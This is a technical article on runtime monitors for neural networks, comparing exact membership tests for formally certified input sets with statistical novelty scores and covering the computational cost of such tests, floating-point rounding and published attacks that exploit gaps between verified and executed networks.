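# Exact membership tests for certified sets and statistical novelty scores as runtime checks on neural networks

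## Verified regions, runtime monitors and novelty scores

A neural network is a function f that maps a list of n numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, to a list of m numbers, such as a score for each class of object or a steering command. Training fits the parameters of f to examples. Engineers who put a network into a car or an aircraft want reason to believe that it will behave acceptably on inputs that nobody tried during development. Formal verification provides this for a limited region of inputs by proving mathematically that f has a stated property at every point in the region. If that region is smaller than the range of inputs the system will meet, the deployed system needs a runtime monitor, which examines each input as it arrives and either accepts it for the network or rejects it.

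A monitor can check whether an input lies inside the region that the proof covers. It can also compute a novelty score, which measures how little the input resembles the training data, and reject inputs that score too high. The two methods agree on many inputs, which can make the score seem like an adequate substitute for the region check.

### What a proof over a region establishes

Running a network on a test input checks that input and no other. A proof, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, covers every input in a specified region. The statement to prove has two parts, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the input specification and the output specification. Write C for the set of inputs that meet the input condition and ψ for the condition on the output. The verification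 problem is to decide whether

for every x in C, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Verification tools search for a counterexample, an x in C at which ψ(f(x)) fails. If a tool shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

Researchers most often study local robustness, which says that the output class does not change within distance r of a given input x₀:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(x₀),

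where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this formula and motivates it with noisy sensors and uncleaned data. Written this way, the property compares the network only with itself. A network that mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit can be perfectly robust around that photograph. The definition in *Scaling Neural Network Verification* is stricter, because it takes the correct class of x₀ as given and requires f to output that class throughout the neighbourhood.

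Regions usually have one of a few simple shapes:

- A box has a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i.
- A polytope is a bounded set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b.
- A norm ball contains every point within distance r of a centre z: ‖x − z‖ ≤ r.

Every box is a polytope, and a norm ball is a box (specifically a cube) if "distance" means the largest difference in any single coordinate. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out that boxes can also describe regions that do not surround any particular input. All three shapes are explicit sets, meaning a computer can store them as numbers (bounds, inequalities, centres and radii) and compare an input with them directly. A membership test gives a yes or no answer to whether an input lies in a given set, and for these shapes it takes only simple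 arithmetic.

Once a property has been proved for every input in C, C is a certified set for that property. The proof gives no information about inputs outside C, because the proved statement covers only members of C. If one network has the property everywhere, another can match it at every point of C and still violate the property just outside C.

The boundary of C often marks only where verification stopped, not where the network starts to make errors. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the property holds on a region, while an incomplete verifier is faster but may answer "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function with three possible outputs: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A region with output 0 stays uncertified even if the property holds for f throughout it.

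A correct proof may also concern inputs that hardly ever occur. Coverage, the share of inputs met in operation that fall inside the certified set, can be close to zero. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that in language processing, a ball around the vector that represents one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. Moreover, the f in the proof is a function on real numbers, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the theoretical neural network. The deployed system runs a program that approximates this function, and the guarantee carries over only as far as the approximation preserves the property.

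### The monitor and its fallback

A monitor is of little use unless the system has a fallback for inputs the monitor rejects. In the Simplex architecture, a standard way of combining the two, a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one when the monitor detects danger. The idea goes back at least to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design in that paper as a switch between a high-assurance control subsystem and a high-performance one.

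In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify a slow Bubble Sort program but not a fast, complicated one. She runs the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it only rearrange the items. The wrapper then checks that the output is in order, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the fast program finishes late or returns an unsorted list, the system uses Bubble Sort instead. The combined system therefore sorts correctly even if the fast program fails, and quickly whenever it works.

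Physical control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a given command is correct. Sha's solution is to execute a command only if the resulting state would still lie within the stability margin. His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

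The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a mechanism does not depend on the internal workings of the primary controller, so an unverified neural network can take the pilot's place. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

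Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no safety rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules for all future time. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set. A monitor that tested only the constraint set would therefore switch to the backup controller too late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the design of this switching logic as the key challenge of a Simplex system. To switch in time, the monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) computes a region that contains every state the system could reach shortly, checks whether the safety certificate still holds there, and triggers the fail-safe before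 the system leaves the certified region.

Later designs relax parts of the scheme. Traditionally, the simple controller keeps control forever after a switch, but *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to the neural controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback controller with checks at runtime.

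A monitor that tests a network's certified set C has the same structure as Simplex but relies on a different proof. In classic Simplex, the proof concerns the fallback controller, not the complex one. With a certified set, the proof concerns the network itself and justifies letting it act on inputs in C. Inputs outside C still need a fallback, which may be poor, so rejecting an input can itself be unsafe. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that it is hard to design a simple controller without machine learning for vision-based systems. The default is then to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a highway.

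### Novelty scores, misses and false alarms

*A review of novelty detection* defines novelty detection as the task of classifying test data that differ in some respect from the data available during training. A procedure fitted on the training data gives each input a novelty score, which is meant to be higher the less the input resembles that data. The monitor rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold.

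The distance from the input to the training data is a natural novelty score, and *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) suggests using it to measure uncertainty about the network's behaviour. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes a score based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. An autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as the score. Other monitors use the values of neurons in an inner layer of the network, called a feature layer, instead of the raw input.

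The case for novelty scores rests on the empirical expectation that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treats novel inputs as an important potential source of errors and investigates how the degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the outputs. The expectation is reasonable, but it is not a proof. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) wrote of monitors for out-of-distribution inputs and unfamiliar neuron activations that "their reliability is not guaranteed".

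An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. This definition is imprecise in practice because nobody has the distribution itself, only a sample from it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) acknowledge in a footnote to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously. The meaning of "novelty" also varies. Ferreira and colleagues use it only for inputs whose true label is not among the network's classes, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. Here it means any dissimilarity from the training data.

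A monitor commits a miss when it accepts an input on which the required property fails, and it raises a false alarm when it rejects an input on which the property holds. Neither definition depends on the training distribution. Ferreira and colleagues similarly argue for judging monitors by whether they catch the network's actual errors, because some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are not. The two kinds of mistake have to be weighed together because, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a network whose monitor rejects every input is safe but performs badly.

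A membership test for a certified set produces no misses, provided that the proof is sound and applies to the program that actually runs. It can produce many false alarms, because it also flags inputs outside the set on which the network behaves well. A novelty score with a threshold can produce both misses and false alarms.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a verifier has proved some property on the set C of points with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. C is a polytope, a unit square with one corner cut off. The training data consist of two points, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). The novelty score of an input is its straight-line distance to the nearest training point, and the threshold is 0.2.

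| Input | Position relative to C | Set test | Novelty score | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | inside; the sum is 0.5 | accepts | 0.07 | accepts |
| (1.2, 1.2) | outside; both coordinates exceed 1 | rejects | 0.57 | rejects |
| (0.9, 0.7) | outside; the sum is 1.6 | rejects | 0.14 | accepts |
| (0.5, 0.1) | inside; the sum is 0.6 | accepts | 0.32 | rejects |

The score test's alarm at (0.5, 0.1) is certainly false, because the proof shows that the property holds there. The proof does not cover (0.9, 0.7), so the property may fail there, in which case the score test missed the failure, or hold, in which case the set test raised a false alarm. The set test also rejects (0.8, 0.8), a point the network trained on, because its coordinates add up to 1.6, which puts it outside C.

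The regions also differ considerably in size. The score test accepts two discs of radius 0.2, which together cover only about 18% of the area of C. The disc around (0.2, 0.2) lies wholly inside C, but about 72% of the disc around (0.8, 0.8) lies outside it. Area poorly predicts how often each test will reject inputs in operation, because real inputs cluster. If operational inputs were spread evenly over the two discs, the score test would accept all of them and the set test would reject about 36%. An engineer with a weak fallback might therefore prefer the score test, but would have no proof covering that 36%.

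### Whether the test is exact and whether the set is certified

Comparing a membership test for a certified set with a statistical novelty score involves two separate questions, whether the procedure decides membership in its set exactly and whether anyone has proved the required property on that set. Describing the contrast as exact versus fuzzy merges them.

In the example, the score test is as exact as the set test. The points at most 0.2 from a training point form a union of two discs, and a computer can decide whether a point lies in it just as definitely as it can check the inequalities of C. However, no proof covers the network's behavior on the discs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng et al., 2018) describes a monitor that likewise has an exact test but no such proof. It stores the pattern of neurons in a layer that switch on for each training input, then flags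 any new input whose pattern is not in the store. The lookup determines, without any statistical estimate, whether the pattern occurred in the training data, but not whether the network's output is right.

A certified set can also have an inexact membership test. Suppose an engineer replaces the inequalities that test membership in C with a small learned classifier that imitates them. C is still certified, but the classifier will sometimes accept a point outside C, which the proof does not cover.

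A set built from data can also be certified afterwards. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a feature layer over the data set, then adds a small margin to form a box. This box is only a summary of the data. If a verifier can prove that no vector of neuron values in the box leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output, the box becomes a certified set, and the guarantee holds for every input whose neuron values stay inside it. The runtime check compares each neuron's value with its two bounds, both before and after the proof.

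## Deciding whether a point lies in a box, polytope or norm ball

A verifier can take hours to prove a property on a set. The monitor then has to check whether each new input lies in that set before the next input arrives, which may leave only a few milliseconds. The time this check takes depends on the set's shape and how the computer stores it. Every set in this section has a stored description; without one, the monitor would have to run the verifier itself.

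Throughout, n is the number of values in an input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

### Boxes and polytopes

To test whether x lies in a box lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, the monitor compares each coordinate with its two bounds. Accepting an input takes 2n comparisons, or 301,056 for the image. Rejecting one usually takes fewer, because the monitor can stop at the first bound that x violates.

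A polytope Ax ≤ b has one inequality for each of the m rows of A. The monitor computes the dot product a·x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ of each row a with the input x and compares it with the matching entry of b. This takes about mn multiplications and nearly as many additions. Rows with many zeros need less arithmetic. A box, for example, is a polytope with 2n inequalities, each involving a single coordinate. Checking the image against a box takes 301,056 comparisons, whereas multiplying out the full matrix would take 2n² multiplications, about 45 billion, to get the same answer.

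A polytope is also the set of all weighted averages of its vertices. If the computer stores the vertices v₁, …, vₖ instead of the inequalities, then x belongs to the polytope exactly when some weights satisfy

λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ = x, λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Finding the weights means solving a linear programme, a system of linear equations and inequalities, with k unknowns and n + 1 equations. Solvers do this in polynomial time, but they need far more computation than a single pass of comparisons, and their running time varies from input to input, which is awkward in a control loop.

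Both answers come with evidence that is easy to check. For example, the point (0.2, 0.3) is inside the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it is the average of those vertices with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The point (0.7, 0.6) is outside, because its coordinates add up to 1.3, while those of each vertex add up to at most 1. For any point x outside a polytope with vertices vᵢ, there is a vector a for which a·x is greater than every a·vᵢ.

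The choice between inequalities and vertices can decide whether a test is feasible at all. The cube −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 has 2n facets, the flat faces that correspond to its inequalities, but 2ⁿ vertices. The cross-polytope reverses these numbers. Its 2n vertices are the points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and all others zero, which gives a tilted square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. Its 2ⁿ facets correspond to the inequalities

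s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ ≤ 1, one for each choice of signs sᵢ = ±1.

With n = 50, each shape has one description with 100 items and another with about 10¹⁵. For the cross-polytope, one comparison can replace all 2ⁿ inequalities. The largest of the 2ⁿ sums is the one in which every sign matches its coordinate, and it equals |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. All the inequalities therefore hold exactly when this sum is at most 1.

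The description matters even more if the monitor has to test a set of possible inputs, such as every true value consistent with a noisy sensor reading. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) reports a result by Freund and Orlin on deciding whether one polytope lies inside another. The problem is co-NP-complete if the inner polytope is stored as inequalities and the outer one as vertices, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The other three combinations can be solved in polynomial time.

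*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) explains that when the outer polytope is given by inequalities a·y ≤ b, it is enough to find the largest value of each a·y over the inner set and compare it with b. For a measured point x with sensor error of at most eᵢ in coordinate i, that largest value is a·x + |a₁|e₁ + … + |aₙ|eₙ. The monitor can compute the error terms in advance, so allowing for the noise adds almost no computation at runtime.

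### Norm balls and ellipsoids

Three norms are common in verification. For a centre z and radius r, the conditions are:

- ℓ∞ ball: the largest |xᵢ − zᵢ| is at most r.
- ℓ1 ball: |x₁ − z₁| + … + |xₙ − zₙ| ≤ r.
- ℓ2 ball: (x₁ − z₁)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)² ≤ r².

Each test takes n subtractions and about as many other operations. The ℓ2 test compares the squared distance with r² to avoid a square root. The ℓ1 ball is a cross-polytope scaled by r and centered at z.

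The radius of a norm ball is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value in a 224 × 224 RGB image changes by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale. The changed image is then 0.004 from the original in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 590 in ℓ1.

An ellipsoid is an ℓ2 ball stretched along some directions. A point x lies in it if (x − c)ᵀP(x − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that determines the axes. The test takes about n² multiplications, or about 2n if the axes line up with the coordinates, because P is then diagonal. For the image, a full P has 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and needs about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ellipsoids with a full P are therefore practical for a controller with ten state variables but hardly for raw images.

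### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

Verification tools often describe sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G with p columns, called generators, and contains the points

c + Gα, where every entry of α lies between −1 and 1.

A point x belongs to the zonotope exactly when some α in this range satisfies Gα = x − c, so the membership test is again a linear programme, with p unknowns and n equations. If G is square and invertible, the only candidate is α = G⁻¹(x − c). The monitor can then store G⁻¹, compute α with n² multiplications and check that every entry lies in range. Converting the zonotope to inequalities also avoids the linear programme, but the number of facets can grow quickly. For example, a zonotope with 20 generators in general position in ten dimensions has 335,920 facets.

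As with other polytopes, testing whether a zonotope contains another set is harder than testing whether it contains a point. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, deciding whether one zonotope fails to lie inside another takes time whose exponent grows with the dimension. This is equivalent to deciding whether a two-layer network without bias terms can output a positive number. Even a simple question about a small network can therefore be much harder than testing whether a point lies in a certified set that has already been computed.

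The table gives the storage and computation needed for sets with the dimension of an image. A polytope in n dimensions is unbounded if it has fewer than n + 1 inequalities, so the polytope in the second row is the box of valid pixel values with 1,000 more inequalities added. A zonotope needs at least n generators to have any volume.

| Set, with n = 150,528 | Stored numbers | Main cost of one test |
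|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁵ comparisons |
| Pixel range plus 1,000 dense inequalities | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ multiplications |
| ℓ2 ball | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵ multiplications |
| Ellipsoid with a full matrix | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications |
| Zonotope with n dense generators, inverse stored | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications |

Polynomial zonotopes replace Gα with polynomials in the entries of α, so they can represent curved and non-convex sets. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that deciding whether such a set intersects a half-space is NP-hard, even if every term is a product of two variables. The theorem does not cover membership of a single point, but one more step extends it to that case.

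The proof starts from a graph with a set E of edges and uses the polynomial

p(α) = ½ · (sum of αᵢαⱼ over all edges between i and j).

The minimum of p over −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 is k* − |E|/2, where k* is the smallest number of edges one must delete to make the graph bipartite, so that its vertices split into two groups with edges only between them. Finding k* is NP-hard. The values of p form a one-dimensional polynomial zonotope. Because p is continuous and p(0) = 0, this set is an interval containing everything from the minimum to 0. For any k up to |E|/2, the set therefore contains k − |E|/2 exactly when k* ≤ k. For larger k, k* ≤ k always holds. A fast membership test would thus solve the graph problem. For a triangle, the set is the interval from −0.5 to 1.5. It contains −0.5 (k = 1) because deleting one edge makes a triangle bipartite, but not −1.5 (k = 0) because a triangle isn't bipartite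 with all its edges in place.

In practice, tools enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one and split the original into pieces if the enclosure is too loose. Huang and colleagues show that the enclosure's error has no upper limit and can increase after a split. In one of their examples, the result was still far from the true set after an hour.

An enclosure is also the wrong kind of approximation for a monitor. One example of theirs is the set of points

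(4 + β + 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁³α₂, 4 + 2α₂ + 2α₁³α₂),

with all three variables between −1 and 1. The two coordinates of every point in this set add up to at least 2. The enclosing zonotope treats α₁³α₂ as a fourth independent variable and so contains (−2, 0). A monitor that tested the zonotope would accept this point although no proof covers it. To avoid misses, a simplified set has to lie inside the certified set.

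### Unions of many sets

Certified sets often consist of many pieces, such as one ball around each of K training images. An input is in the set if it is in any of the pieces. The simplest method is a linear scan, which tests the pieces in turn and takes up to K times as much computation as a single test.

Control engineers have long faced the same problem in explicit model predictive control. An ordinary predictive controller solves an optimisation problem before every command, while the explicit version solves it in advance for all states. This divides the state space into polytopes, each with a simple formula for the command. At runtime, the controller only has to find the polytope that contains the current state, which is called point location. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) describes a linear scan of the polytopes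 as the simplest method. Its motor controller has 13 polytopes and four state variables, so a scan takes little computation.

A search tree is faster when there are many regions. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026), each node holds one hyperplane. The controller computes an inner product to find which side of the hyperplane the state lies on, follows that branch, and repeats until it reaches a leaf with the command formula. The depth of the tree bounds the lookup time and grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. A lookup in a balanced tree over a million regions takes about 20 inner products. Leaves with identical formulas can share storage, and a monitor could merge many more leaves than a controller because each of its leaves needs only "accept" or "reject". The main difficulty is building the tree, since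 a hyperplane that separates some regions may cut through others, which then appear in both branches.

A grid can be faster still. The engineer divides each axis into intervals and stores an answer for every cell. The monitor computes the cell number of each coordinate and looks up the answer, which takes about n operations however many sets there are. If a cell lies only partly inside the certified set, the engineer can mark it "reject", which causes some false alarms, or list the few sets that need an exact test. Storage limits grids to problems with few inputs, such as aircraft collision avoidance, because a grid with ten intervals per axis has 100,000 cells for five inputs and ten billion for ten. Hash tables can save some of this space, and *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis* (2015) cites work that uses them to trade time against storage in point location.

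None of this transfers easily to images. With 150,528 values per image, a plain scan of one million balls takes about 1.5 × 10¹¹ subtractions per input. The centres occupy about 150 gigabytes at one byte per value. Reading them from memory at one terabyte per second would alone take 0.15 seconds, while a camera that takes 30 images per second allows only 0.033 seconds for each image.

If all the balls have the same radius r, x belongs to their union exactly when its nearest centre is at most r away, so the test becomes a nearest-neighbour search. Tree-based searches save time by ruling out whole groups of centres that are too far away. They can rarely do this in high dimensions, because distances between points become nearly equal. For points with independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the distance is about 6% of its mean in n = 100 dimensions and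 only 0.15% in n = 150,528. In high dimensions, known exact methods with a worst-case guarantee either take about as long as checking every centre or need storage that grows exponentially with n. Real images are distributed very differently from these random points, so tree-based searches can be faster on them, but without a guarantee.

Fortunately, a monitor does not need to know which centre is nearest, only whether some centre lies within r, and r is usually small compared with the distance between two unrelated images. This allows two exact shortcuts:

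- The monitor can stop adding up a distance as soon as the partial sum exceeds the limit. For an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a single pixel value that differs by more than two grey levels rules out a ball.
- The average pixel values of two images can differ by at most their ℓ2 distance divided by √n. For r = 0.5, any ball whose centre differs from the input by more than 0.0013 in average brightness cannot contain it. If the average brightness of the centres is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, sorting them by brightness leaves about 4,300 of the million balls to test.

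Neither shortcut improves the worst case, in which many centres closely resemble the input.

The monitor can also use an approximate index to quickly find centres that are probably close to x, then test each candidate ball exactly. If the index misses the only ball that contains x, the monitor raises a false alarm, but it never accepts an input outside the union of the balls.

### Rounding in the membership test

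The conditions above assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation to the nearest such number. A membership test that is exact for real numbers can therefore give a wrong answer near the boundary of the set.

Box tests avoid this because comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. The bounds themselves may need rounding when they are stored, however. The decimal number 0.1 has no finite binary form, so an engineer should round it up when storing it as a lower bound and down when storing it as an upper bound. The ℓ∞ ball is almost as safe. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that its test consists only of separate subtractions and a maximum, so errors do not accumulate. An engineer can avoid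 even the subtraction errors by computing zᵢ − r and zᵢ + r in advance, rounding both inward and testing the resulting box.

Polytope inequalities and the other two balls involve sums, which do accumulate rounding errors. In the two-dimensional example above, the point (1, 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴) violates the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 by about 0.00000006. Both coordinates are valid 32-bit floating-point numbers, but their 32-bit sum rounds to exactly 1.5, so the monitor accepts a point outside the certified set.

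To prevent this, an engineer can shrink the set that the monitor tests. A standard result in numerical analysis says that the computed value of a·x differs from the true value by at most about

n · u · (|a₁x₁| + … + |aₙxₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any order of the additions, provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format. If the monitor accepts x only when the computed value is below b by at least this margin, it cannot accept a point that violates the inequality. For the sum of all pixel values in the image, the margin can reach about 1,350 in 32-bit arithmetic but only 0.0000025 in 64-bit arithmetic. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but a guarantee has to use the worst case.

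Tests that use a linear programme need a margin for another reason, which is that a typical solver works in floating point and accepts weights that satisfy the equations only to within a small tolerance. It may therefore accept a point slightly outside the polytope. The engineer can allow for this by proving the property on a slightly larger set than the one the monitor tests.

Interval arithmetic computes the margin at runtime by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Each inequality then certainly holds, certainly fails or remains undecided. A monitor that rejects undecided inputs can still raise false alarms near the boundary, but rounding in the test cannot make it accept a point outside the set.

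### Verified conditions for a neural car controller

An engineer can also have the checking program itself verified. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents tools that do this for controllers of physical systems. It builds on ModelPlex, which turns a safety proof into a formula that a computer can evaluate at runtime. The formula defines a set of permitted pairs of states and commands, so the monitor checks what the controller actually decided.

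Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate ModelPlex with a toy car at position p that must stay at positive positions. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. An engineer first writes down a rule for safe commands, here p + Tv > 0, and proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that any controller which obeys the rule keeps the car safe forever. ModelPlex then derives the runtime condition

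p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0,

where the plus signs mark values after the controller has acted and t is a clock. With p = 10 metres and T = 2 seconds, the monitor accepts any velocity above −5 metres per second.

The actual case study concerns a car that follows another on a highway, with a network that chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The proof assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment. For holding the speed, the condition is

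xₑ + vₑ²/(2B) + Tvₑ + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B),

if both cars brake with the same deceleration B. Here xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the controlled car, xₒ and vₒ those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The left side is where the controlled car would stop if it began to brake only after T seconds, plus one car length. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, B is 5 metres per second squared, T is one second and L is five metres. The positions must then differ by more than 25 metres for the monitor to permit holding the speed. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires more than 50 metres. These are polynomial inequalities in a few variables, so each test takes only a handful of operations.

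Prebet and colleagues first tried to verify the network. The verifier ran for 3.6 hours and found thousands of regions in which the network chose unsafe actions. Without a monitor, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated drives in which the car in front braked hard. With a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with a fallback, it never crashed. A gentler variant, which used the permitted action that the network ranked highest, also avoided every crash.

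This test used a Python version of the monitor, which lacked VeriPhy's guarantees for compiled code, and every drive started from a state in which a crash was still avoidable. With a second network, the researchers found 221 simulated crashes in which the car had braked in time according to the proof. These crashes came from numerical errors in the simulator and disappeared when it computed the motion in finer steps.

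To keep the running program faithful to the formula, the full VeriPhy pipeline replaces real arithmetic with intervals whose endpoints are machine numbers, and a verified compiler translates the result into machine code. In one example, a robot may drive on only if its distance d from an obstacle is at least εV, where V is its top speed and ε is the longest time between two decisions. If the intervals for d and εV overlap, the test is undecided and the robot stops. Because the safety proof covers stopping in every state, an unnecessary stop reduces performance but not safety.

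Bohrer and colleagues list the parts that still have to be trusted: the cores of two theorem provers, a handwritten parser, the arithmetic solver, and the isolation of the monitor's memory from the unverified controller. The proof also depends on a model of the physical world. A second monitor compares successive sensor readings with that model and signals an error if the readings do not fit.

### Rounding inside the network

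The car monitor checks the network's command, so rounding errors inside the network cannot invalidate its guarantee. They can invalidate the guarantee of a monitor that tests only whether an input lies in a certified set, because that monitor relies on a proof that is usually about the network computed in exact real arithmetic rather than the program that runs.

Jia and Rinard exploited this gap in networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using the complete verifier MIPVerify. They took an image that the verifier had certified within some ℓ∞ radius and dimmed it until the verifier only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the network came closest to an error, and made tiny random changes to that point until the running network misclassified it.

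The attack was tried on 32 images from each of the two datasets, against five common implementations of the same network operations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On one fast implementation with larger rounding errors, it succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. All of these adversarial images lie inside the ball that the verifier had certified, so an exact membership test would accept them, and each would count as a miss.

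Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.09999, provides no guarantee. Shrinking the ball works for the membership test because the test's error has a known bound. The network's own rounding error may be much larger, and shrinking the ball does not account for it unless someone has bounded that error too.

The order of operations can matter as well as their precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but subtracting before adding gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses sums like this as hidden switches in a digit classifier. Added neurons detect the precision or the order of addition and then change the network's behaviour. On a graphics processor, one modified network was 0.11% accurate when it handled images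 one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten at once. All eight verifiers tested, some in several configurations, missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches.

Because these networks were built to deceive, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary ones. Murray studied a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions but assumes that the network computes with real numbers. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, his search found none among the test images.

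Murray then added a bias of one million to each neuron of the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it increases the rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found a misclassified image within the certified radius for 24 of them. Making the same change to the CIFAR-10 classifier let Murray refute 7.9% of its certificates. Real-number proofs may be adequate in practice for a network the engineer trained normally, but they are unsafe for weights from an untrusted source.

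To fix this, Murray bounds how far the floating-point output can differ from the real-number output anywhere in the ball, and certifies an input only if the network's margin is large enough to allow for that difference. The certifier rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted, and took milliseconds per input. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program used in the experiments does not. The method covers fully connected networks with simple activation functions.

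Another option, suggested by Jia and Rinard, is to restrict the network's weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. The true result of a layer's sums is then a multiple of a known step. If the computed result is always off by less than half a step, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the true result, whatever order the computer adds the terms in.

Engineers could also verify the network's program code directly, which accounts for the actual arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code. One implements SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but the 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at 15 and a slightly smaller value at 15.000003. On average, the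 verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

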